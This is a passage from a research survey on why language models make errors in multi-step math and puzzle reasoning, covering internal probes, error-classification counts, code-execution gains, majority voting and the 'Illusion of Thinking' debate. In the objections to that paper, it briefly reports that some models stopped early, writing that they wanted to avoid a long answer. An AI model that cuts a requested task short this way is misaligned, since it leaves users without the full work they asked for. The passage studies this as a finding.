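Ye and colleagues also trained networks with different numbers of layers. For each depth, they trained two networks, one with about twice as many parameters as the other. At a given size, a network with fewer layers has wider layers. The table gives average accuracy over all the test sets, including the longer problems.

| Layers | Smaller networks | Larger networks |
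|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72.2% | 68.6% |
| 8 | 90.3% | 91.3% |
| 12 | 91.9% | 92.1% |
| 16 | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 94.0% | 94.7% |

Doubling the parameters of a four-layer network did not help. Most of the benefit of depth came between four and eight layers, and later gains were small on average. The advantage of depth over size was greater on long problems. At 32 operations with the question at the end, the larger 4-layer network solved 27.3%, while the smaller 20-layer network solved 87.4% with about half the parameters.

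Probing each layer separately suggests a reason. Early layers identified needed quantities close to the one in the question, and later layers identified those further away. In the manatee problem, the network would first mark organs per manatee as needed, then the salivary glands, and then the quantities those depend on. Each further step back takes more computation before the network writes its first step. Ye and colleagues point out that a network could manage with fewer layers if it wrote this backward reasoning down.

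*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) tests the effects of depth and parameter count separately, using a simpler version of iGSM written in symbols instead of sentences. Accuracy rose from 24.5% with one layer to 73.2% with eight. A single layer applied eight times also reached 73.2% with an eighth of the eight-layer model's parameters, so the gain came from the number of successive computations.

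*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) reports that models rely on shortcuts when they do several steps of arithmetic without writing them down. These shortcuts work when the training problems follow a fixed pattern, but fail when, for example, a variable is being subtracted.

### Right answers with invalid steps

The retrained networks were less accurate on long problems than the originals. They gave the right answer to 98.8% of problems with 15 operations but only 58.0% with 23. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the right answers came with invalid steps. More than half of these invalid solutions were correct in form and arithmetic and failed only because they broke the problem's dependencies. Some of the right answers were probably luck, since always answering zero is right about 15% of the time.

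Puduppully and colleagues also trained networks on solutions that belonged to other problems. These networks never wrote a valid solution, yet they answered 82% of the problems correctly at the lengths they had trained on, mostly the short ones. A network can therefore reach an answer in a way that its written steps do not show. A probe that predicts a bad step may explain why the network wrote that step but not how it got the answer.

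### GPT-4 and other models trained on ordinary text

Ye and colleagues could not probe GPT-4, so they compared its written errors with those of their own networks. They gave the spring 2024 versions of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o five worked examples, simpler wording, and arithmetic modulo 5. GPT-4 Turbo was close to guessing on problems that needed 9 or more operations, and GPT-4o on problems that needed 11 or more. The failed solutions shown in the paper include quantities that are unnecessary or introduced too early, as the small networks' failed solutions do. The paper shows this similarity in only a few examples and does not report how often each error occurred. The similarity is not evidence that GPT-4 has a false internal state.

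The problems in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) would allow a larger behavioural comparison. They also come from graphs, with distracting quantities added, and a program checks each step against the correct path.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated part of the original experiment in a more ordinary language model. They replaced 0.09% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's training data with iGSM problems. The model then solved some problems longer than any it had trained on. The effect was small but statistically significant. They report only the model's answers and written solutions, not its internal states.

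In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, the closest replication in larger models, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) used probes to recover much of the dependency graph from several model families, including the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, on logic puzzles and GSM8K. However, they found no early warning of failure. On the logic puzzles, the graph was about equally readable at the start of right and wrong solutions, and a difference appeared only as the model wrote.

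They also changed the internal states, which Ye and colleagues did not do. When they pushed the states of a 4-billion-parameter model toward the true graph, the number of previously wrong solutions that the model continued correctly rose from 47 of 363 to between 63 and 73. The push hardly affected previously correct solutions. This suggests that the graph in the network's state influences the answer. But the comparison was with no push, so a random push of the same size might also have corrected some solutions.

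### Early signs of failure in larger models

Other researchers have trained probes to predict whether a whole solution will fail, without identifying which quantity is wrong. They usually score these probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong solution gets a higher predicted chance of failure than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on MATH problems. For one 3-billion-parameter model, a probe on the first written step scored 0.79, while a classifier given only the step's text scored 0.59. To check whether the probe was simply detecting hard problems, the researchers compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The probe clearly rated the wrong ones lower for three of four ordinary models,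 but not for the fourth or for a reasoning model.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split. Early hidden states add little to a prediction that already accounts for the question's difficulty, but they still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

Running a model again from different points in its solution is a better test of which errors are systematic. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, did this with two Qwen3 reasoning models (4 and 8 billion parameters) on hard math problems. In more than half of the wrong solutions, the model almost never succeeded from any point they tried, including the start, so these failures are not slips. In a second group, the model could still have succeeded until one step ruined the solution. In the smallest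 group, it could have succeeded from every point they tried, which fits a slip.

The probes distinguished these groups poorly. One trained to predict whether the answer was right scored 0.81, only slightly above the 0.77 to 0.78 of a classifier that used features of the text. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this probe rated 81% of the solutions ruined by a single step as probably correct. No single probe located that step more accurately than a rule based only on the solution's length.

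## Why the studies disagree and what gains from code show

Published shares of calculation errors range from 7% to more than 70%, partly because the studies test different models and partly because they count errors differently. The counting rules alone can change a share by a factor of five. Gains from code execution are also easy to misread, because they do not measure what a network cannot compute.

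### The counts side by side

In *STREET*, Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues (2023) counted wrong steps, whereas most researchers count wrong answers. They had GPT-3 and T5, a much smaller model, write numbered steps and name the facts or earlier steps that each step used. The researchers read failed solutions to GSM8K problems and attributed about 12% of GPT-3's wrong steps and about 30% of T5's to calculation errors.

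| Study | Problems and model | Unit counted | Labels per unit | Labelled by | Share of calculation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | GSM8K, LaMDA 137B | 50 wrong solutions | One | Researchers | 8% |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | GSM8K, GPT-3 and T5 | Wrong steps | Not stated | Researchers | 12% and 30% |
| Wang and colleagues | GSM8K, text-davinci-003 | 46 wrong answers | One | Researchers | 15% |
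| Zhong and colleagues | GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82 wrong answers | One | Researchers; model judge | 7%; 22% |
| Yang and colleagues | GSM8K with original and larger numbers, six open models | Wrong answers | One | Model and program | 25% to 72% |
| Lewkowycz and colleagues | MATH, Minerva 8B | 201 selected problems | Usually one | Researchers | 35% |
| Arora and colleagues | Indian entrance exam, GPT-4 | First error in 80 solutions | One | Researchers | 38% |
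| Yoshida and colleagues | MATH, Llama-3.3-70B | 634 labels | One or more per solution | Researchers | 21% |
| Sun and colleagues | Four sets, GPT-3.5 Turbo and o1-mini | All labels | Several per solution | Model judge | 19% and 9% |

This table lists shares of 7%, 19% and 22% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 7% and 22% figures describe the same 82 wrong answers, sorted once by people and once by a model.

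The three hand counts of wrong GSM8K answers agree fairly well for older models on the benchmark's ordinary numbers. The counts were 4 calculation errors in 50 answers, 7 in 46 and 6 in 82, with overlapping 95% intervals. The combined total is 17 in 178, or about 10%. The large differences appear when researchers change the problems, the unit counted or the labeller.

### One set of solutions, several percentages

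LaMDA's 50 wrong solutions show the effect of the rule alone. Four had only calculation errors, 17 had both calculation errors and other faults, and 29 had no calculation errors.

| Rule | Calculation errors | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count solutions with no other fault | 4 | 50 solutions | 8% |
| Label the earliest fault | 4 to 21 | 50 solutions | 8–42% |
| Label every kind of fault | 21 | 67 labels | 31% |
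| Count solutions with any calculation error | 21 | 50 solutions | 42% |

There are 67 labels if each of the 17 mixed solutions gets one for calculation and one for its other fault. If each solution is instead classified by its earliest fault, the share of calculation errors depends on how often the miscalculation came first, which Wei and colleagues do not report.

Researchers can also divide the number of calculation errors by all the problems a model attempted. LaMDA failed 86% of the problems, so its share only drops from 8% to 7%. But the share for text-davinci-003 halves, from 15% of wrong answers to 7% of problems. If a model fails only 3% of problems, an 8% share of failures is about one problem in 400.

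### Steps, first errors and faulty references

Counting steps can raise or lower the share of errors classified as calculation errors. In the pencil solution that starts with 14 × 12 = 148, the next two lines, 148 − 28 = 120 and 120 ÷ 20 = 6, are calculated correctly from a wrong number. The share is 100% if only the first line counts as wrong, but one in three if every line with a wrong value does. A misreading in the first line of a long solution can also produce several wrong steps, which makes the calculation share look smaller.

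Ribeiro and colleagues also found that in about 37% of the GSM8K outputs they read, the model had misunderstood the question or used a wrong formula. This figure is a share of outputs, while the 12% and 30% are shares of steps, so they can't be added or compared directly. On AQuA, the multiple-choice set, both models often gave an answer in the last step that did not follow from its equation. Ribeiro and colleagues put this at about 28% and counted it separately from calculation errors, which were again about 12% of wrong steps. Someone who defines a calculation error as a right expression with a wrong value might well merge the two.

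Labelling the first error tends to hide later miscalculations, as in the count by Arora and colleagues, and in long reasoning it may pick out a slip that the model later corrects. Labelling the decisive error avoids the second problem but requires judging what would have happened without that error.

The numbers in the problems matter at least as much as the rules for classifying errors. Yang and colleagues found shares ranging from 25% to 72%, so a share measured on GSM8K does not carry over to financial reports or engineering problems.

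Wrong reference answers distort the counts most for strong models. Suppose that 1% of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, about 13, have a wrong reference answer. A model that solves all 13 correctly will have those solutions marked wrong. They would make up about 1% of LaMDA's 1,130 failures, but a third of the 40 failures of a model that scores 97%. A judge who has to name an error in each of those solutions will name one that isn't there, and the class of that error will depend on the judge. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reference answer, which would make it easier for GPT-4o to invent an error in a correct solution when the reference answer is wrong.

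### An argument from code to the network

Gains from code seem to offer a way around labelling. If a model does better when an interpreter runs its program, one could argue as follows:

1. Solutions in text and solutions in code differ only in who does the calculating.
2. The errors that disappear with code were therefore calculation errors.
3. Those errors show what the network cannot compute by itself.
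4. The errors that remain show the limits of its planning or reading.

Each step sounds reasonable, but the experiments support none of them without qualification.

### Code changes more than the arithmetic

PAL raised accuracy on tasks with almost no arithmetic. In one of them, the model has to produce a sequence of words from an instruction such as "Repeat the word duck four times, but halfway through also say quack". Gao and colleagues report that Codex got 68.8% of these right with written steps and 90.6% with programs. On questions about a table of penguins, its accuracy rose from 79.2% to 93.3%. In these tasks the interpreter mostly repeats, looks up and keeps track of things, so the first claim is true only if "calculating" includes all of that work.

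The external calculator gives a narrower comparison because it changes only the equations. In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen and colleagues report that Codex scored 45.3% on AQuA with or without the calculator, and 54.1% when it wrote programs. They attribute the calculator's lack of effect to its rigid processing, which misses many equations. That may explain part of the difference, but the effects of variable names and explicit definitions on Codex's programs show that the form of the solution matters too.

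The second claim fails for a related reason, which is that the published gains are net figures. Codex solved about 84 more GSM8K problems with programs than with text, but it could have gained 84 and lost none, or gained 150 and lost 66. By a rough estimate, calculation may explain about half of the net gain. Codex failed 34.4% of the problems in text, and if 10% of those failures were pure calculation errors, as in the hand counts, exact arithmetic would have added 3.4 points, compared with the 6.4 points that programs added. Recomputing the arithmetic in the failed text solutions, as Shrestha and colleagues did for other models, is a better way to identify calculation errors.

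### Voting over 40 solutions

Even a genuine calculation error may be only a slip, in which case majority voting should close much of the accuracy gap between text solutions and programs. The gap should remain if the model almost never gets the value right.

Both groups ran this comparison with Codex and took the most common answer from 40 solutions. The table shows accuracy in percent and the gap in percentage points. The first row comes from Gao and colleagues, and the others come from Chen and colleagues. TabMWP contains word problems with small tables, and ConvFinQA contains financial questions asked in a conversation.

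| Problems | Text, one solution | Program, one solution | Gap | Text, 40 votes | Program, 40 votes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (PAL) | 65.6 | 72.0 | 6.4 | 78.0 | 80.4 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K | 63.1 | 71.6 | 8.5 | 78.0 | 80.0 | 2.0 |
| SVAMP | 76.4 | 85.2 | 8.8 | 86.8 | 89.1 | 2.3 |
| AQuA | 45.3 | 54.1 | 8.8 | 52.0 | 58.6 | 6.6 |
| TabMWP | 65.2 | 73.2 | 8.0 | 75.4 | 81.8 | 6.4 |
| TAT-QA | 61.4 | 69.0 | 7.6 | 63.2 | 70.2 | 7.0 |
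| ConvFinQA | 45.6 | 64.6 | 19.0 | 47.9 | 67.3 | 19.4 |
| FinQA | 40.4 | 64.5 | 24.1 | 44.4 | 68.1 | 23.7 |

On GSM8K and SVAMP, voting removes most of the advantage of programs. With voting, Codex could usually solve in text the problems it had otherwise solved only in code, so most of these errors were slips. On the three financial sets, voting barely changes the gap between text and programs. Chen and colleagues attribute the large gaps on FinQA and ConvFinQA mainly to miscalculations with large numbers, often in the millions. They also accepted text answers on FinQA within 0.1% of the reference, so small rounding errors do not explain the gap there.

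Both papers report a voted text score of 78.0 on GSM8K and credit it to an earlier study of majority voting, so the text and program scores may come from different prompts and sampling settings. If those differences shifted a score by even a point or two, it would matter, because the remaining gap is only 2.4 points. The voted text scores for SVAMP and AQuA seem to come from the same study.

Sampling settings probably do not explain the FinQA result. Chen and colleagues sampled their 40 solutions at a lower temperature than Gao and colleagues, so the solutions varied less, and voting cannot help if all the solutions are alike. But on GSM8K, voting raised the programs' accuracy by 8.4 points in both studies.

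FinQA therefore looks like a case where Codex has a real limit, but voting measures that limit only indirectly. Suppose that 12 of 40 solutions give the right value and the other 28 are spread over many wrong ones. The right value wins the vote even though 70% of the solutions are wrong. If only one solution in 40 is right, the right value will almost certainly lose. A failed vote shows that the right value is rare under a particular prompt, but not that the network cannot produce it. Codex worked out its FinQA answers in short written steps. A prompt that made it divide digit by digit might have worked better, as a prescribed method helped DeepSeek-R1 with long addition.

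The limit also varies by model. GPT-4 solved 58.2% of FinQA problems with text and 74.0% with programs, a gain of 15.8 points, compared with 24.1 points for Codex.

### Slips that remain in code

The same table weakens the fourth claim. Voting raised the accuracy of Codex's GSM8K programs from 72.0% to 80.4%, which removed 30% of the failures. The interpreter's arithmetic was already exact, so these failures were slips in reading, planning or writing the program. They are not evidence of a limit on planning, because Codex planned the same problems correctly in most or many of its other attempts. On FinQA, voting removed only 10% of the programs' failures. Most of the errors recur, as they would if Codex kept misreading a problem's table in the same way.

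A second difficulty is that failures to carry out a plan can look like failures to make one. Even with an interpreter, the model has to carry out part of the plan itself. One way to test separately whether it can do that reliably is to give it the plan.

### Failures when the model already has the plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the model receives one or more of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. If "drive" is 14 and "alone" is −5, the total after those two words is 9.

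All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. When they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Sinha and colleagues give a formula for how long a model should last if it gets each step right with the same probability *p* and never corrects itself. It reaches a success rate *s* at a length of about

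*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

At a step accuracy of *p* = 0.99, the model should complete 69 steps before its success rate falls to 50%. At *p* = 0.999 it should complete 693, so a tiny improvement per step allows a much longer task. If the success rate is below 50% by turn 15, average step accuracy is below 95.5%, so later steps must have been less accurate than the first.

One reason is that the models' own errors made further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. The more wrong answers the conversation contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they too got worse when it did. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not get worse, possibly because their written reasoning did not refer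 back to the earlier answers.

These are execution failures in the sense that the prompt supplied the plan, but not all of them are calculation errors. Looking up the wrong number would count as a value grounding error in a program, while adding a number incorrectly would be a calculation error. The models did much better when they had to do only one of the two operations. A researcher who saw only a wrong total after 50 turns could not tell these errors apart and might mistake them for a breakdown in reasoning.

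The experiment also shows why a wrong majority answer is poor evidence that a model can't do a task. Sinha and colleagues sampled as many short answers from Gemma 3 12B as fit in the token count of one written chain of thought, then took the most common answer. Voting helped only a little, while the written chain helped a great deal. The model could do the task when it wrote down the intermediate totals, but rarely when it had to answer immediately, even with repeated attempts.

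Models could handle far more words in a single turn when they reasoned at length before answering. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could handle per turn while being right at least 80% of the time. Large models that answered at once managed at most six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. The researchers therefore describe their results as observations about current models, not as properties of the transformer, the network design these models share.

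Written steps make a similar difference on tasks without arithmetic. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, gave models lists of equalities such as *a* = *b* and *b* = *c* and asked whether two of the variables were equal. With reasoning off, DeepSeek-V3.2 was wrong on about 4% of pairs that the list connected directly, 58% of pairs two links apart and 85% of pairs three links apart. All these pairs are equal, so the model must have answered "no" for most of the longer chains, which is a consistent failure rather than a slip. With reasoning on, its error rate on problems of the same size (144 variables) stayed at or below about 1%. Running code would also have solved these problems, but that gain would not have shown that the model was unable to follow a chain of equalities.

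### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A public dispute over what such failures mean began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of reasoning models on four puzzles. The researchers could make each puzzle harder by adding pieces, and a simulator checked every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The other puzzles were Checker Jumping, where red and blue checkers in a row change sides, and Blocks World, where the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

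Each model's accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain puzzle size, and near that size the models began to write less reasoning instead of more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize. When the prompt included the complete algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, the models still failed at about the same size, and supplying an algorithm for Checker Jumping did not help either. This result is the most relevant to error classes because it shows that the models did not fail for lack of a plan, at least on these two puzzles.

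A week or so later Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected on three grounds:

- **Impossible puzzles.** River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, so models scored zero on problems that nobody could solve. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism.
- **Length.** A list of moves takes about 10 tokens per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens rules out more than 12 or 13 disks. Some models also broke off early and wrote that they wanted to avoid a long answer.
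- **Format.** When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, most of the programs were right and took fewer than 5,000 tokens. The full list has 32,767 moves. Lawsen had run only a few trials.

The first objection is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper to cover only River Crossing problems with fewer than six pairs. The main result still holds, because the models had mostly failed from three pairs on, and the three-pair problem takes 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's River Crossing solutions went wrong after about four moves, although it could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Such an early failure probably comes from a bad plan or a misapplied rule rather than an accumulation of small errors. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models have seen few examples of River Crossing in training.

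The objection about length explains less than it seems to. Accuracy collapsed at around eight disks, where the solution has 255 moves and takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the token limit and suggests that models cut their answers short even with tokens left. But stopping early cannot explain a wrong move in the middle of a list, and the first illegal move typically came at about move 40.

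The programs are the strongest part of the reply. A model that can write a correct program for 15 disks has the plan in some form, so its failure to list 255 moves is a failure to execute. Shojaee and colleagues do not really dispute this, but they say they wanted to test whether models can carry out logical steps themselves, which a program copied from training data would not show. The two sides mostly agree on what goes wrong in the Tower of Hanoi and disagree about whether to call it a failure of reasoning.

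Some of these failures are also intermittent. DeepSeek-R1 never solved the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi when it always chose its most likely next token, but it completed all 255 moves in 18.2% of attempts when its tokens were sampled at random.

### The puzzles with an interpreter

Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, repeated the puzzles with four models and gave them tools. One of their comparisons changed little except whether the model did the calculating. The model wrote code for the puzzle in both conditions, then either a Python interpreter ran the code or the model worked through it itself. The prompts also differed somewhat. With Python, each of the four models solved the Tower of Hanoi in all five attempts at every size up to 13 disks. When the models worked through the code themselves, none succeeded with nine disks or more. The errors that disappeared with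 Python were clearly errors of execution.

The pattern was different for Blocks World. With Python, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all five attempts at every size from 3 to 13 blocks, while DeepSeek-V3, which does not write long reasoning first, succeeded in one attempt out of five at every size. Neither model's score fell as the puzzle grew, which is what one would expect if a program works either for all sizes or for none. The remaining difficulty is writing a correct program. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes did so, so its failures may be very frequent slips rather than a complete inability.

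No model solved Checker Jumping with three or more checkers of each colour, with or without Python. The smallest of these puzzles takes 15 moves, and its pieces have only 140 possible arrangements, so a simple search program would find the solution immediately. Unless the zero scores come from a fault in the answer format or the scoring, the models must have got the rules or the program wrong. Some of the River Crossing scores are doubtful too. Song and colleagues report four successes out of five for DeepSeek-R1 on puzzles with 7 to 13 pairs, but they kept the original boat sizes, and Lawsen says those puzzles have no solution.

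A bad plan can survive the use of code, but code can also expose it, as a case study of the River Crossing puzzle shows. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, gave GPT-4o and o4-mini a Python tool and a version of the puzzle too large for an exhaustive search, with 20 pairs and a boat for four. GPT-4o ran a plausible but wrong strategy and presented an invalid solution. The reasoning model o4-mini also started with a wrong strategy, but it simulated the crossing, found that a rule was broken, and switched to a method that worked. Without the tool, o4-mini had declared some solvable puzzles impossible. Khan and colleagues describe single conversations and give no success rates, but o4-mini's recovery clearly shows code removing a planning error. Anyone who infers a model's limits from what code fixes would have counted it as a calculation error.

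### A proposed limit on tracking long sequences

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) make the most direct claim that such failures reflect the design of the network. They tested twelve models on puzzles that require finding a sequence of operations to turn one arrangement of items into another. Accuracy was between 17% and 42% with written reasoning and between 76% and 94% with tools. Without tools, it fell below 50% once the shortest solution reached 19 to 31 steps, depending on the model.

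They argue that attention spreads more thinly as the solution grows, making each step slightly more likely to go wrong than the one before. Further training on solutions of the best length raised accuracy by only 0.9 points, which they take as evidence that the architecture sets a ceiling.

The evidence for a ceiling is incomplete. The researchers' own calculation puts the total capacity of attention far above what these puzzles require, and the spreading of attention that they measured accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors that their formula needs. A different kind of training might also succeed where theirs did not. The models had to find the operations as well as apply them, so the gain from tools reflects both search and execution, whereas the running totals in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues required only execution. GPT-5 kept those totals for over 2,000 steps, so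 a limit of 19 to 31 steps cannot apply to every kind of sequential work.

Guo and colleagues place most GSM8K-type problems well within their limit. These problems are too short for gradually losing track to explain why Codex still failed more than a quarter of them even when its arithmetic was exact.
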